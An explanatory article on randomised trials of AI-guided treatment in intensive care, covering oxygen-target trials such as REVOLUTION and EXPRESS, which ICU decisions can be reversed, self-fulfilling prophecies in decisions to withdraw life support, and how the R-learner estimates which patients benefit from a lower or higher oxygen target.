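# Clinical trials of AI-guided treatment for critically ill patients: design, safety, consent and oversight

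## What these trials test, and on whom

Clinical trials of AI-guided treatment in intensive care units (ICUs) compare critically ill patients for whom an AI system advises on part of the treatment, or adjusts it directly, with patients whose doctors and nurses work without the system. ICUs treat people whose organs are failing or may soon fail, and most of the treatments in these trials are forms of life support, meaning the machines and drugs that do the work of those organs. Hospitals have for some years used AI to warn staff that a patient is getting worse. Trials of whether AI advice on treatment helps more patients survive are much newer, and the largest one announced, REVOLUTION, is not due to enrol its first patient until 2028.

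### The patient on a ventilator

About half of all Australians will enter an ICU in their lifetime, according to *Professor Carol Hodgson* (2025), a profile from Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council. British ICUs admit around 184,000 people a year, and over 30 per cent of them need a ventilator, according to the ISRCTN registry entry for a large trial, *Intensive care unit randomised trial comparing two approaches to oxygen therapy (UK-ROX)* (2020).

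A ventilator pushes a mixture of air and oxygen into the lungs, usually through a tube that runs from the mouth into the windpipe. Few people tolerate the tube fully awake, so staff sedate most patients, at least at first. Sedated patients cannot agree to join a trial. They also cannot describe their symptoms, so staff rely on monitors that continuously track heartbeat, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and on laboratory tests of blood that nurses draw several times a day.

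In the United States, two to three million critically ill adults a year go onto a ventilator, and 30 to 40 per cent of them die before leaving hospital, according to *Personalized oxygen therapy for critically ill adults*, a grant summary from the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Other estimates start at 25 per cent. UK-ROX enrolled 16,500 ventilated patients in almost 100 British units, as the University of Plymouth reported, and about 35 per cent of them died within 90 days. Deaths are frequent enough for a trial to use them as its outcome, whereas a trial in healthier people would have to rely on a blood test or a symptom score.

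Staff choose how much oxygen the ventilator delivers, from 21 per cent of the gas (ordinary air) to 100 per cent. A fingertip sensor shows the effect by measuring oxygen saturation, or SpO2, the share of the blood's oxygen-carrying protein that is loaded with oxygen. An oxygen target is the range of SpO2 that staff aim for. The lower-oxygen group in UK-ROX had a target of 90 per cent, with 88 to 92 acceptable, and staff had to set the bedside alarms to sound at either limit. According to the trial-review site Critical Care Reviews, they could switch off the upper alarm once a patient was breathing ordinary air, since there was no extra oxygen to remove. A high target, 96 to 100 per cent, leaves a margin of safety if saturation suddenly drops, but exposes the body to more oxygen than it needs, which may injure tissue. A low target avoids this excess but brings the patient closer to having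 too little oxygen.

Blood pressure poses a similar problem. Severe infection can relax the blood vessels so much that the pressure is too low to push enough blood through the kidneys and brain. Staff then give a vasopressor, a drug that tightens the vessels, and adjust the dose as the pressure changes. They can also give fluid through a drip, which fills the vessels but may end up in the lungs. Sabounchi, Kim and Sakhuja write in *Artificial Intelligence for Personalized Critical Care* that choosing between more fluid, a different vasopressor dose and a different ventilator pressure can tip an unstable patient towards recovery or further decline. The best choice may differ between patients with the same diagnosis, and may change for the same patient within a day.

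### Predicting, recommending and controlling

Most AI in intensive care so far predicts what will happen to a patient. An early-warning system takes in vital signs, laboratory results and sometimes doctors' notes, and estimates the probability that the patient will deteriorate, develop sepsis (organ failure caused by infection) or die. The staff alone decide how to respond. Sabounchi and colleagues give the example of a model that forecasts that a patient will need a ventilator within six hours. The forecast doesn't include advice on whether to step up breathing support through a mask, change the sedation or turn the patient face down.

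An advisory system recommends a treatment, such as an oxygen target or a drug dose, which a clinician then accepts or rejects. It uses a treatment rule, which is a fixed procedure, learned from data, that turns a patient's measurements into a recommended treatment. Learning such a rule is harder than learning to predict outcomes, because it requires estimating how a patient's outcome would differ between treatments when only the outcome under the treatment given can be observed. A model may correctly predict that a patient has a 60 per cent chance of dying, for example, without identifying which oxygen target would give the patient a better chance of survival.

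A closed-loop system measures the patient and changes the treatment itself, within limits set by staff. An oxygen device, for example, reads the fingertip sensor continuously and turns the flow up or down. A 2024 review of 21 studies with 1,577 participants, summarised by Critical Care Reviews, found that such devices raised the share of time patients spent inside the prescribed range by about 25 percentage points. A later trial, SAVE-O2 AI, planned to enrol 300 patients at four sites and compare automatic with manual adjustment over 72 hours, according to a presentation at MHSRS, the US military's health research symposium. Both groups had the same target, 90 to 96 per cent, so the trial was designed to test whether a machine holds a target better than busy staff do, not whether the target is right for the patient.

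"AI-guided treatment" means systems that recommend treatment or control it directly. Systems that only predict carry different risks. A false alarm wastes time and attention, and a missed warning leaves the patient with ordinary care, but the system hasn't proposed a treatment in either case. An advisory system can recommend the wrong oxygen target to a doctor who can't quickly tell that it is wrong, and a closed-loop system can deliver too much or too little oxygen before anyone checks.

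### Why chance has to choose

Hospital records alone are a poor guide to whether a treatment works. Doctors give more oxygen to sicker patients, so the records link high oxygen to death even if the oxygen does no harm. A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning treatments by chance. Mega-ROX, an international trial comparing higher and lower oxygen levels, assigned patients using computer-generated random numbers, according to its entry in the Australian and New Zealand trial registry (ANZCTR). In a large enough trial, the groups are similar in age, illness and everything else, measured or not, so a difference in deaths too large to be explained by chance must come from the treatment.

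The control group does not receive the new treatment and usually gets the care it would have had anyway. The primary outcome is the single result that the investigators name beforehand as the test of success, so that they cannot later pick whichever result looks best. According to its organiser, the Medical Research Institute of New Zealand (MRINZ), Mega-ROX used death in hospital. The American trial PILOT used ventilator-free days, which are the days a patient is alive and off the ventilator within 28 days of enrolment, with death counted as zero.

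A trial of this kind estimates an average treatment effect, the average difference in outcome between two treatments across everyone enrolled. For oxygen targets, these effects have been close to zero. *Oxygen-Saturation Targets for Critically Ill Adults Receiving Mechanical Ventilation* (Semler, Casey, Lloyd and colleagues, 2022), the report of the PILOT trial, found no difference in ventilator-free days between a lower, an intermediate and a higher target. In UK-ROX, 35.4 per cent of patients with the low target died within 90 days, against 34.9 per cent with usual care. An average effect close to zero can mean that the choice of target makes no difference to any patient, or that a high target saves some patients and kills about as many others. In the second case, a rule that correctly matched patients to targets would save lives.

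### REVOLUTION

That second possibility is the reason for the Randomised EValuation of Oxygen Limits Using Tailored IndividualisatiON trial. Paul Young, deputy director of MRINZ and co-clinical leader of the ICU at Wellington Hospital, leads it. The Health Research Council of New Zealand announced in *Major NZ-led clinical trial to test AI-guided treatment of critically ill patients* that it would fund the New Zealand part and the NHMRC would fund the Australian part. The Council's record for *Machine learning to personalise oxygen therapy in the intensive care unit* (2026) lists the New Zealand grant as NZ$4,999,855 over 60 months.

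The trial is to enrol more than 24,000 patients in 50 ICUs. In *$5 million to explore using AI to guide oxygen therapy decisions*, McBeth (2026) reported from an interview with Young that twelve of the units are in New Zealand and should contribute around 7,000 patients. The participants will be adults who need unplanned life support. If the five years run from the award in mid-2026, a start in 2028 leaves about three years for enrolment, and each unit would have to enrol roughly three patients a week.

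Young's team will first refine its model on data from Mega-ROX, which enrolled 40,003 patients. (The Council reports 137 ICUs in 14 countries, while MRINZ's statement on the grant gives 125 sites in 15 countries.) When a patient arrives in the ICU, clinicians will enter personal data, and the model will estimate how much higher rather than lower oxygen levels would help or harm that patient. Doctors will use the estimate to decide the oxygen level, except in the control group, where they will decide without it. REVOLUTION therefore tests an advisory system, apparently one that gives its advice only at admission, since nothing in the announcements suggests that the estimate will be updated as the patient's condition changes.

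The exact list of data the model will use is not public. The team's earlier model used characteristics including age, sex, heart rate, body temperature and the reason for admission, according to Medical Xpress (2024). Buell, Spicer and colleagues (2024) built that version from a past oxygen trial, and the version doctors will see in 2028 is not yet final. Even the main Mega-ROX results still seemed to be unpublished in early December 2026, although the Australian and New Zealand Intensive Care Research Centre (ANZIC-RC) expected them this year, according to its *Annual Report 2025*.

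REVOLUTION also appears to have no public registry entry or protocol. That is no cause for suspicion more than a year before the first patient enrols, but it leaves much of the design unclear. The announcements mention survival but not when the investigators will count deaths, and they give no figures for "higher" and "lower" oxygen. They also don't specify whether individual patients or whole ICUs will be randomized, how far doctors may depart from the model's estimate, how the investigators will handle consent, or when they would stop the trial early. Registration before the first enrolment matters most for the primary outcome, because it gives outsiders a dated record to compare with the eventual publication.

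Young has said that the findings could save hundreds of thousands of lives a year worldwide even if the reduction in deaths is modest. The Council estimates that about twenty million people a year need life support, so one fewer death per hundred of them would save 200,000 lives a year. Saving that many would require nearly every ICU in the world to use the model, and the model to work as well in all of them as in Australia and New Zealand.

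### Is it the first?

The Council calls REVOLUTION "the first major clinical trial worldwide" to test whether more ICU patients survive when they get "AI-guided treatment using machine learning". The claim that it is the first depends on almost all of those qualifiers.

Randomised trials have already tested whether AI improves survival in intensive care, and two have reported fewer deaths, but with systems that give warnings rather than guide treatment. *Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care* (Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho, 2026) covers ten randomised trials, with about 100,000 patients in total, found in a search up to November 2025. Five tested AI and five tested other computerised decision support. The two that reported fewer deaths tested a model that predicts sepsis and an early-warning system built with machine learning.

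Closed-loop devices are a weaker challenge. Several of the earlier studies involved ventilators, so randomised evidence on machines that adjust life support by themselves predates REVOLUTION. But the 21 studies had 1,577 participants in total, far too few to show an effect on survival, and the main result was time spent within the target oxygen range. Many of these controllers also follow rules that engineers wrote, so they don't count as "using machine learning".

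The most studied advisory systems use reinforcement learning to learn a sequence of doses from old records. *Does Reinforcement Learning Improve Outcomes for Critically Ill Patients* (2024), a systematic review, found no study that had demonstrated better outcomes in patients. Every reported improvement over clinicians was an estimate, based on past data, of what would have happened if staff had followed the system's advice.

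The real rival is EXPRESS, a trial of much the same idea at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, which is to enrol 3,000 adults on ventilators. According to the copy of its registry entry held by Syfrah (2026), a model inside the hospital's electronic records picks one of two oxygen saturation targets for each patient, 98 per cent (range 96 to 100) or 90 per cent (range 88 to 92). Clinicians in the control group choose without the model, and the primary outcome is death in hospital within 28 days. A later copy, Tundra Space's *Examination of Personalized SpO2 Targets* (2026), gives 12 May 2026 as the start date and lists the trial as enrolling by invitation. Matthew Semler, who leads EXPRESS with Adam Wright, is also a named researcher on the REVOLUTION grant.

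EXPRESS comes first by about two years, so the Council's claim depends on the word "major", which is defensible. If a third of patients die under usual care and patients are randomised individually, a trial of 3,000 has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about five deaths per hundred patients, which would be a very large effect for a change in oxygen target. With 24,000 patients, the detectable difference falls to a little under two per hundred. EXPRESS also runs in a single hospital, where the model's developers work, so a good result there would be weak evidence of benefit in a unit in Dunedin or Darwin. REVOLUTION is the first announced trial of machine-learned treatment advice with enough patients and hospitals to find a modest effect on survival.

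EXPRESS is due to collect its last primary-outcome data in December 2029, when REVOLUTION should be partway through enrolment. If the EXPRESS result is clear in either direction, the REVOLUTION investigators will have to decide whether they can keep assigning patients as planned.

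## Choosing the decision: which mistakes can be undone

EXPRESS and REVOLUTION both apply their models to the oxygen target, which is a sensible place to start because a nurse can change the setting back in seconds. But a reversible setting can still cause an irreversible injury. If a ventilator delivers far too little oxygen for ten minutes, turning the oxygen back up restores the patient's saturation, but the brain cells that have died do not recover.

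Three intervals determine whether staff can undo a mistake: the time they take to notice it, the time the correction takes to work, and the time the body tolerates the error before the damage becomes permanent. The patient escapes lasting harm if the first two together are shorter than the third. Trial designers can shorten the first by having staff check more often. They can lengthen the third by keeping the system's recommendations close to usual care, because the body tolerates a small error for longer than a large one. The table ranks common ICU decisions from most to least forgiving. The times are approximate, and frail patients have less time in every row.

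| Decision | When a serious error shows | When damage may become permanent | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen target | Seconds to minutes, on the fingertip sensor | Minutes if saturation collapses; unknown for a slightly wrong target | Change the setting; works within minutes |
| Blood-pressure drugs | Seconds to minutes, on the monitor | Minutes to hours | Change the dose; works within minutes |
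| Insulin | At the next blood sugar test, often an hour or more later | Within hours if blood sugar falls very low | Stop the insulin and inject sugar; works within minutes |
| Fluids | Hours, as the lungs or tissues swell | Hours to days | Drugs or dialysis; takes hours to days |
| Removing the breathing tube | Minutes to a few days | Minutes if the airway closes | Put the tube back, which carries its own risk |
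| Withdrawing life support | Never | Death often follows within hours | None |

### Settings that staff can change back

Limiting the range of recommendations is the simplest protection. The EXPRESS model can recommend only one of two targets that ICUs already use, so even if it recommended the worse one for every patient, treatment would stay within ordinary practice.

A cap does not prevent subtler errors. If the higher target is slightly wrong for a patient, the saturation stays within the range, no alarm sounds, and a death looks like the result of the original illness. Nobody at the bedside can detect such an error, because it shows up only in a comparison of the groups. A trial of oxygen advice therefore needs independent experts to monitor the results as they accumulate.

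Advice also goes out of date. A patient who arrives with a head injury may have pneumonia by the fourth day, and an estimate made at admission won't reflect that. Investigators can give each recommendation an expiry time, after which staff return to usual care unless the model has run again on new measurements.

With blood-pressure drugs, the greater danger is a false reading. If the line that measures pressure in an artery comes loose, the monitor may show a steep drop that hasn't happened, and a closed-loop system would respond by giving more of the drug. The system needs a limit on each change of dose, a limit on the total dose, and a rule that hands control back to staff whenever a reading is missing or implausible.

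Mistakes with insulin, which ICU staff use to lower blood sugar, are harder to catch in time because staff usually test blood sugar only at intervals, and sedation hides the confusion that would otherwise warn them it is too low. A trial can require a fresh test before any recommended increase in insulin, and can bar the system from recommending insulin when blood sugar is below a set level. Excess fluid is slow to remove, and a series of reasonable doses can add up to too much, so a daily cap matters more than a cap on each dose.

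### Taking out the breathing tube

Staff remove the breathing tube when a patient seems able to breathe without help, usually after a test period with little or no support from the ventilator. If they are wrong, they have to put the tube back, sometimes in a hurry and in a patient with little strength left. Waiting also does harm, because each extra day on a ventilator brings more sedation, muscle weakness and risk of lung infection.

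Patients who pass the breathing test are not all equally safe to extubate. Hornick (2026), in *Machine learning deems low-risk extubation failure as high*, reported on ventilated adults whose tubes staff had removed. A machine-learning model rated 18.7 per cent of them as at high risk of extubation failure, although they met the traditional low-risk criteria. These ratings are only predictions, so they don't show that staff misjudged those patients, but they do suggest that such a model could serve as a second opinion.

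One cautious design would let the model recommend delaying the removal of a breathing tube, but not removing one that staff had planned to leave in. If the model recommended waiting, a second clinician would examine the patient. Bad advice would then usually keep the patient on the ventilator for another day, and staff could reconsider the next morning.

### Withdrawing life support

Most deaths among critically ill patients follow a decision to limit, forgo or withdraw life support, according to *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* (Elmer, Coppler and colleagues, 2025). Doctors and families make that decision because they expect a poor outcome even if treatment continues. The best-studied case is cardiac arrest, in which the heart stops and the brain goes without oxygen. Many patients whose hearts restart remain in a coma, and doctors use reflexes, scans, blood tests and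 recordings of brain activity to predict whether they will wake.

These predictions account for many deaths. *Implementation of locally processed neuron-specific enolase is associated with improved guideline-concordant neuroprognostication* (2026) covered 321 patients admitted after a cardiac arrest outside hospital, using local records from an Australian and New Zealand intensive care database. Doctors withdrew life support from 69 of them because of such a prediction, and 68 of the 69 died in hospital. Only 32 patients met the criteria for brain death.

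A self-fulfilling prophecy is a prediction that people act on in a way that brings about the predicted outcome. Mertens, King and colleagues (2021), in *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, explain why ordinary checks miss it. If doctors wrongly predict a good outcome and continue treatment, the error shows when the patient fails to recover, but if they predict a poor outcome and withdraw treatment, the patient dies whether or not the prediction was right. Suppose a model predicts death for 100 patients, ten of whom would have recovered with more time. If staff withdraw life support from all 100, the records will contain 100 apparently correct predictions, and a new version of the model trained on those records learns that patients like those ten always die.

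A model can harm patients while its measured accuracy stays the same or improves, so monitoring accuracy can miss the harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) proves this for a simple case. A model predicts each patient's chance of a good outcome, such as survival, from one yes-or-no characteristic. Before the model is introduced, every patient gets the treatment. Afterwards, only patients whose predicted chance exceeds a threshold get it. Accuracy is measured by the AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen survivor a higher predicted chance than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. If the treatment never lowers anyone's chance of survival, the AUC after the change is at least as high as before, even though the new policy harms any group that loses a treatment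 it would have benefited from.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. In one group of 100 patients, 60 would survive if kept on life support, and in a second group of 100, 20 would. A model that predicts a 60 per cent chance of survival for everyone in the first group and 20 per cent for everyone in the second has an AUC of 0.71. If staff withdraw life support from everyone with a predicted chance below 30 per cent, the whole second group dies, including the 20 people who would have lived, and the AUC rises to 0.86.

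Another common check is calibration, which means comparing forecasts with outcomes. Of the patients given a 20 per cent chance of survival, about 20 per cent should survive. The model in this example would fail the check, since none of them do. But the usual response is to update the model, which here would lower the forecast for the second group from 20 per cent to zero and make the mistake permanent. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also proved that a model that is well calibrated both before and after its introduction cannot have changed outcomes, and so was useless for the decision.

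### How often predictions of a poor outcome are wrong

Researchers can only estimate what would have happened to a patient who died after life support was withdrawn. Elmer and colleagues studied 2,391 patients who were comatose after cardiac arrest at a centre in Pittsburgh, of whom 1,431 died without anyone learning whether their brains could have recovered. Three or four specialists from an international panel of 38 reviewed each of these cases and separately estimated the patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive if life support had continued. In 913 cases (63.8 per cent), at least one expert put the chance at 1 per cent or more.

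The study is better evidence that experts disagree than of how many patients could have lived. In 48 per cent of cases, some reviewers put the patient's chances below 1 per cent and others put them at or above it. The study does not show that two-thirds of these patients could have lived, because the 1,431 include 564 who died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest, and the typical estimate was below 1 per cent. At least one expert put the chances at 10 per cent or more in 203 cases, and all the reviewers did so in only 18. The experts also knew that the patients had died, which may have made them more pessimistic, and they had gained their experience in hospitals where withdrawal hides mistakes.

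Patients whose treatment continues provide more direct evidence. *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026) followed 101 patients at eight German hospitals who were still comatose after three days and whose life-sustaining treatment was not withdrawn in the first four weeks. A year later, 33 of them had a good outcome, which ranged from no symptoms to moderate disability. Among these patients, 5 of 29 tested in the first week lacked basic eye reflexes, a standard sign of a poor outcome, but only 1 of 33 did by the second week. The worst patterns on an electroencephalogram (EEG), which records electrical activity in the brain, wrongly predicted a poor outcome in 2 of 19 such patients in the first week and in none of 20 by the second.

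Combining tests helped even more. None of the 16 patients with two or more bad signs by day 14 had a good outcome, and Goetze and colleagues cite Korean and Italian studies, done where withdrawal was rare or absent, that found no false alarms for any recommended pair of tests. But the numbers are small. The EEG result is based on 20 patients, so the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as 17 per cent. The combined signs also identified fewer than a quarter of the patients who did badly, leaving most families without a clear answer.

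Some evidence suggests that doctors mostly withdraw life support from the right patients. Goetze and colleagues excluded 39 people because of early withdrawal, and their test results were as bad as, or worse than, those of patients who did poorly on continued treatment. *Prognostic value of 'late' electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation* describes a hospital that usually observed patients for at least seven days. Some patients stayed on life support despite poor test results, and long-term follow-up found no unexpected late recovery among them.

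Careful practice of this kind is far from universal. *Prevalence, reasons, and timing of decisions to withhold/withdraw life-sustaining therapy* (Naito, Sakuraya and colleagues, 2023) examined 510 such decisions in patients whom doctors had resuscitated with the help of a heart-lung machine. The median time of the decision was day two, and the most common day was the first. In *Use of Prognostication Instruments in Prognostication Procedures of Postanoxic Coma Patients*, doctors limited treatment early in about a third of the patients whose prognosis was indeterminate. Patients who don't respond may also still be aware. In *A Brain-Computer Interface May Give Unresponsive ICU Patients a Voice*, published in October 2026, Columbia University Irving Medical Center described unresponsive patients who could control a computer tone through an EEG. A model trained on bedside notes would have counted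 them as unaware.

### Waiting, blinding and independent assessment

Trials can require a minimum wait before anyone acts on a prediction. *Higher versus lower mean arterial blood pressure after cardiac arrest and resuscitation*, the protocol of the MAP-CARE blood-pressure trial, rules out withdrawal of life support for an expected poor outcome until a formal assessment at 72 hours or later. It makes exceptions for patients with brain death, irreversible failure of several organs, or an advance directive or terminal disease discovered after enrolment. *Early Prediction of Neurological Outcome After Cardiac Arrest*, the 2026 protocol of an observational study, also bars withdrawal on neurological grounds alone before 72 hours. The German results suggest treating three days as a minimum, because most of the false alarms there came from tests on about the fourth or fifth day and disappeared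 when doctors repeated the tests.

Investigators can also hide a new prediction from the treating team until the outcome is known, but few do. Mertens and colleagues cite a review in which only 9 of 73 studies of such tests reported blinding the treating doctors. Blinding prevents the new model from causing deaths, but the outcome data can still be biased because doctors act on the older tests. If an older test wrongly predicts a poor outcome and doctors withdraw treatment, the patient dies, and the death counts as a correct prediction for the new model if it made the same mistake. Leaving out everyone who had treatment withdrawn doesn't fix this, because the remaining patients are less severely ill. Counting everyone who had treatment withdrawn as a possible survivor is hardly more useful, since in the Pittsburgh data that would raise the share of good outcomes from 26 to 86 per cent.

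The third protection is to separate the forecast from the decision. In MAP-CARE, a doctor from outside the treating team assesses the patient's chance of recovery without knowing which blood-pressure target the patient received, and makes no recommendation about withdrawing life support. Trials of AI advice on oxygen or fluids need the same arrangement, even though their models don't predict recovery. Staff who distrust the AI might withdraw life support sooner from patients it had advised on, and the trial would then wrongly attribute the resulting harm to the treatment.

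### Letting AI inform the decision

A trial that tests predictions as a guide to withdrawal cannot blind the team that receives them, so it has to rely on its control group to detect harm. If staff who see the predictions withdraw life support from patients who would have recovered, more patients will die in that group than in the control group. Unlike any measure of accuracy, this comparison can show that too many patients died, although it can't identify which deaths were mistakes. Reviews still tend to begin with accuracy. For example, *Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care*, from October 2026, cites a retrospective study of predictive accuracy to support using AI for prognosis after cardiac arrest.

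A proposal from Amsterdam models doctors' decisions instead of predicting outcomes. In *Behaviour artificial intelligence technology to support the decision-making process*, Thoral, de Metz and colleagues (2026) presented 36 ICU doctors with 25 invented patients each. For each patient, the doctors chose whether to continue life support, continue it for a trial week, or withdraw it. A statistical model then estimated how much weight they gave to each of twelve criteria. The odds of continuing rather than withdrawing fell about 27-fold when the disabilities in the case description changed from ones the patient might accept to ones the patient would probably not accept. Each additional 15 years of age cut the odds about sixfold.

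A doctor who enters a real patient's details would see what share of colleagues would make each choice. In one example, only 9 per cent would continue treatment. The system learns from doctors' choices rather than patients' deaths, so a death after treatment is withdrawn cannot falsely confirm its output. But those choices rest on beliefs about who recovers, which the doctors formed in hospitals where withdrawing treatment hides mistaken predictions. Thoral and colleagues acknowledge that the tool may reinforce majority opinion. A figure of 9 per cent could put considerable pressure on a doctor who wants to wait. The tool has been tested only on hypothetical cases.

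The case for AI here is strongest where human judgement is inconsistent. Specialists in Pittsburgh often disagreed when reading the same file, and one was more pessimistic than the group in 9 of 12 cases. A patient's survival shouldn't depend on which doctor is on duty or how long that doctor has been awake. A fixed model gives the same answer to the same data at any hour, and can use more test results than a tired person can. Doctors also make irreversible errors in usual care, so keeping AI out of the decision isn't automatically safer.

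Consistency can do harm as well as good if the model has learned from biased records. Elmer, Kurz and colleagues (2023), in *Time to Awakening and Self-Fulfilling Prophecies after Cardiac Arrest*, warn that withdrawing life support may bias the estimates of models trained on observational data. A pessimistic model affects patients in every hospital that installs it, not just the patients of one doctor. Disagreement between doctors also has some value, because the patients whom optimistic doctors keep on life support are the main source of evidence that pessimistic doctors are wrong.

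A first trial could use AI only to recommend delaying the withdrawal of life support, never to recommend withdrawal. The model would flag patients for whom a planned withdrawal looked premature, and an independent specialist would repeat the assessment some days later. A wrong flag would still do harm by prolonging treatment that the patient may not have wanted and making the family wait longer for an answer, but doctors could withdraw life support afterwards. The investigators would also have to measure how well survivors function after six or twelve months, and whether the patient would have accepted the outcome. Counting only deaths would class every withdrawal as a failure, including those that patients had asked for.

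## Learning from past trials which patients benefit: the oxygen model

Another advantage of the oxygen target for a first trial is that several trials have already assigned it at random, so researchers can study which patients did better with which target without relying on doctors' choices. But the trials in general ICU patients found no benefit from higher or lower targets. PILOT compared three targets in 2,541 patients at one American hospital. ICU-ROX assigned 1,000 patients in 21 Australian and New Zealand ICUs to restricted or ordinary oxygen, and Healio's *Conservative oxygen therapy fails to increase ventilatorfree days in mechanically ventilated patient* (2020) reported no significant difference in ventilator-free days.

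UK-ROX then enrolled more patients than all the earlier trials combined. *Conservative Oxygen Therapy in Mechanically Ventilated Critically Ill Adult Patients* (Martin, Gould and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the low target led to 0.7 more deaths per hundred patients by day 90, after adjusting for age, diagnosis and other differences. The 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, ran from 0.7 fewer deaths to 2.0 more. *Conservative versus liberal oxygen therapy for mechanically ventilated patients*, an April 2026 meta-analysis that includes UK-ROX, found no difference in deaths whether the low target was strict or loose. Mega-ROX, which is larger still, has apparently not reported its main result.

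### What an average of zero leaves open

An average difference of zero between the groups could mean that the oxygen target matters to no one, or that it helps some patients and harms as many others. A bigger trial would only measure that average more precisely. To tell the two cases apart, researchers have to check whether the difference between the groups varies with patient characteristics known before treatment.

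Researchers usually check one patient characteristic at a time to see whether a treatment's effect varies. Martin and colleagues tested whether the effect of the low target varied with diagnosis, COVID-19, ethnic group or severity of illness, and found no significant variation. They also cite two trials in narrower groups that did favour less oxygen, one in adults with severe COVID-19 and one in ventilated children. According to ANZCTR, the Mega-ROX investigators saw "a distinct possibility" that patients with some diagnoses need less oxygen and patients with others need more, so they nested separate trials inside the main one. Those trials cover sepsis, brain injury and unconsciousness after cardiac arrest, according to MRINZ.

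But a patient belongs to several subgroups at once. If a 70-year-old has sepsis, a racing heart and failing kidneys, the results for these characteristics may conflict.

The null result in UK-ROX may also have arisen because the two groups got rather similar treatment. Typical saturation was 93.3 per cent in the low-target group and 95.1 per cent with usual care, and many patients stayed above the target range even when breathing ordinary air. Doctors also kept many patients out of the trial. Of 38,479 who were potentially eligible, 16,500 enrolled. *Restrictive Oxygen Use Did Not Improve Outcomes in the UK ROX Study*, an editorial, reports that 6,589 were left out because of a "clinical decision". If doctors withheld the patients for whom they felt sure of the right target, the trial lost some of the people most likely to show an effect, and a model trained on its results would have no data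 on them.

### How the R-learner works

Machine learning can use all the characteristics together. The quantity to estimate is the individualised treatment effect, the predicted difference in outcome between two treatments for a patient with given characteristics:

τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

X stands for what staff know about the patient at enrolment, such as age and heart rate, and x is one set of those values. Y(1) is the patient's outcome with the lower target, and Y(0) is the outcome with the higher one. Death counts as 1 and survival as 0. E means the average over all patients with the values x. If τ(x) is 0.10, ten more of every hundred such patients would die with the lower target than with the higher one.

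Each patient gets only one of the two targets, so even a perfect estimate of τ(x) is an average over patients with the same recorded characteristics. Two of these patients may respond in opposite ways because of something nobody recorded.

The obvious method, building separate models of deaths with the lower and higher targets and subtracting one from the other, is unreliable, as Nie and Wager (2017) explain in *Quasi-Oracle Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*. Each model is simplified separately to stop it fitting noise. If the two are simplified in different ways, the difference between them looks like a treatment effect even if the treatment does nothing.

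Their alternative, the R-learner, starts with two ordinary predictions for each patient: m(x), the probability that the patient dies, given the patient's characteristics but not the treatment, and e(x), the probability that the patient gets the lower target. A flexible model can memorise the patients it learns from, so researchers split the data into parts, often five, and make the predictions for each part with models trained on the others.

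They then subtract each prediction from what happened. The outcome residual, Y − m(X), shows how much worse or better the patient did than expected. The treatment residual is W − e(X), where W is 1 for the lower target and 0 for the higher. These two residuals are related by the treatment effect:

Y − m(X) = (W − e(X)) × τ(X) + noise

The last step is to find the function τ that minimises the sum of the squared differences between the two sides across all patients, plus a penalty for complexity. Any standard machine-learning method can fit τ.

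In an invented group of similar patients, 35 per cent die with the lower target and 25 per cent with the higher, and half get each target. Then m is 0.30, e is 0.50, and the true effect is 0.10. A patient who dies with the lower target has an outcome residual of 0.70 and a treatment residual of 0.50, and the ratio of the first to the second is 1.4. For a patient who survives with the lower target, the ratio is −0.6. With the higher target, it is −1.4 for a death and 0.6 for a survival. The ratios average exactly 0.10 across the group, but each one is far from 0.10, so the method needs many patients to find an effect of realistic size. *Dirichlet-Tree Allocation Priors for Bayesian Causal Forests* (2026) describes the R-learner as a weighted regression of these ratios on the patients' characteristics.

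Randomised data help because e(x) is known. If a trial assigns the two targets with equal probability, e(x) is 0.5 for every patient, however ill. *A Guide to Estimating Conditional Average Treatment Effects in Competing Risks Settings* (2026) points out that the R-learner can then perform well even if its outcome predictions are poor. Better predictions still make its estimates less noisy.

Without equal odds, the analyst has to estimate e(x), and the resulting errors can be large. Nie and Wager use a study of telephone calls that urged Americans to vote, with almost 1.9 million people. The organisers called some kinds of people more often than others. If the analyst ignores this, a call appears to raise turnout by 4 percentage points, but correcting for it rules out any effect larger than 1 point. The correction was possible because the data included the characteristics that mattered. Medical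 records may lack them, for example when a doctor turns up the oxygen because a patient looks grey and doesn't record the reason.

### What the model predicted and what happened

Buell, Spicer and colleagues described the 2024 model in *Individualized Treatment Effects of Oxygen Targets in Mechanically Ventilated Critically Ill Adults*. They excluded PILOT patients with the intermediate oxygen target and trained on the other 1,682, of whom 808 had the lower target and 874 the higher. They tried six algorithms on the PILOT data and kept the best, an R-learner built from boosted decision trees, in which each small tree corrects the errors of the trees before it. Because such models can vary with the random numbers used in training, they built five and averaged the predictions.

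The model's inputs, all available at enrolment, included age, sex, diagnosis, heart rate, blood pressure, breathing rate, temperature, a blood test of kidney function, blood carbon dioxide, the ventilator settings and an estimate of the patient's risk of death. Blood pressure, heart rate, age and carbon dioxide influenced the predictions most. One ventilator mode was also among the ten most important inputs, which is a little worrying because the choice of mode may reflect a hospital's usual practice as much as the patient's condition.

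Buell and colleagues then applied the finished model to 965 patients from ICU-ROX. Across these patients, the predicted effect of the lower target ranged from a 27.2 percentage-point reduction in 28-day mortality to a 34.4 percentage-point increase. To test these predictions, they ranked the patients by predicted effect, split them into thirds, and compared deaths between the randomised groups within each third.

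| Model's prediction | Deaths, lower target | Deaths, higher target | Effect of lower target on deaths, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower target better | 54 of 165 (32.7%) | 61 of 157 (38.9%) | −6.1 (−16.5 to 4.3) |
| Little difference | 47 of 164 (28.7%) | 45 of 158 (28.5%) | 0.2 (−9.6 to 10.0) |
| Higher target better | 51 of 155 (32.9%) | 33 of 166 (19.9%) | 13.0 (3.5 to 22.6) |

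The observed effects follow the predicted order. A test of whether the effect differed between the thirds gave P = .02, meaning that if the effect were the same in all three, a pattern at least this strong would appear by chance in about two of every hundred trials. The test used patients from hospitals in other countries, whose data had not been used to train the model. Earlier studies of this kind had relied on a single trial.

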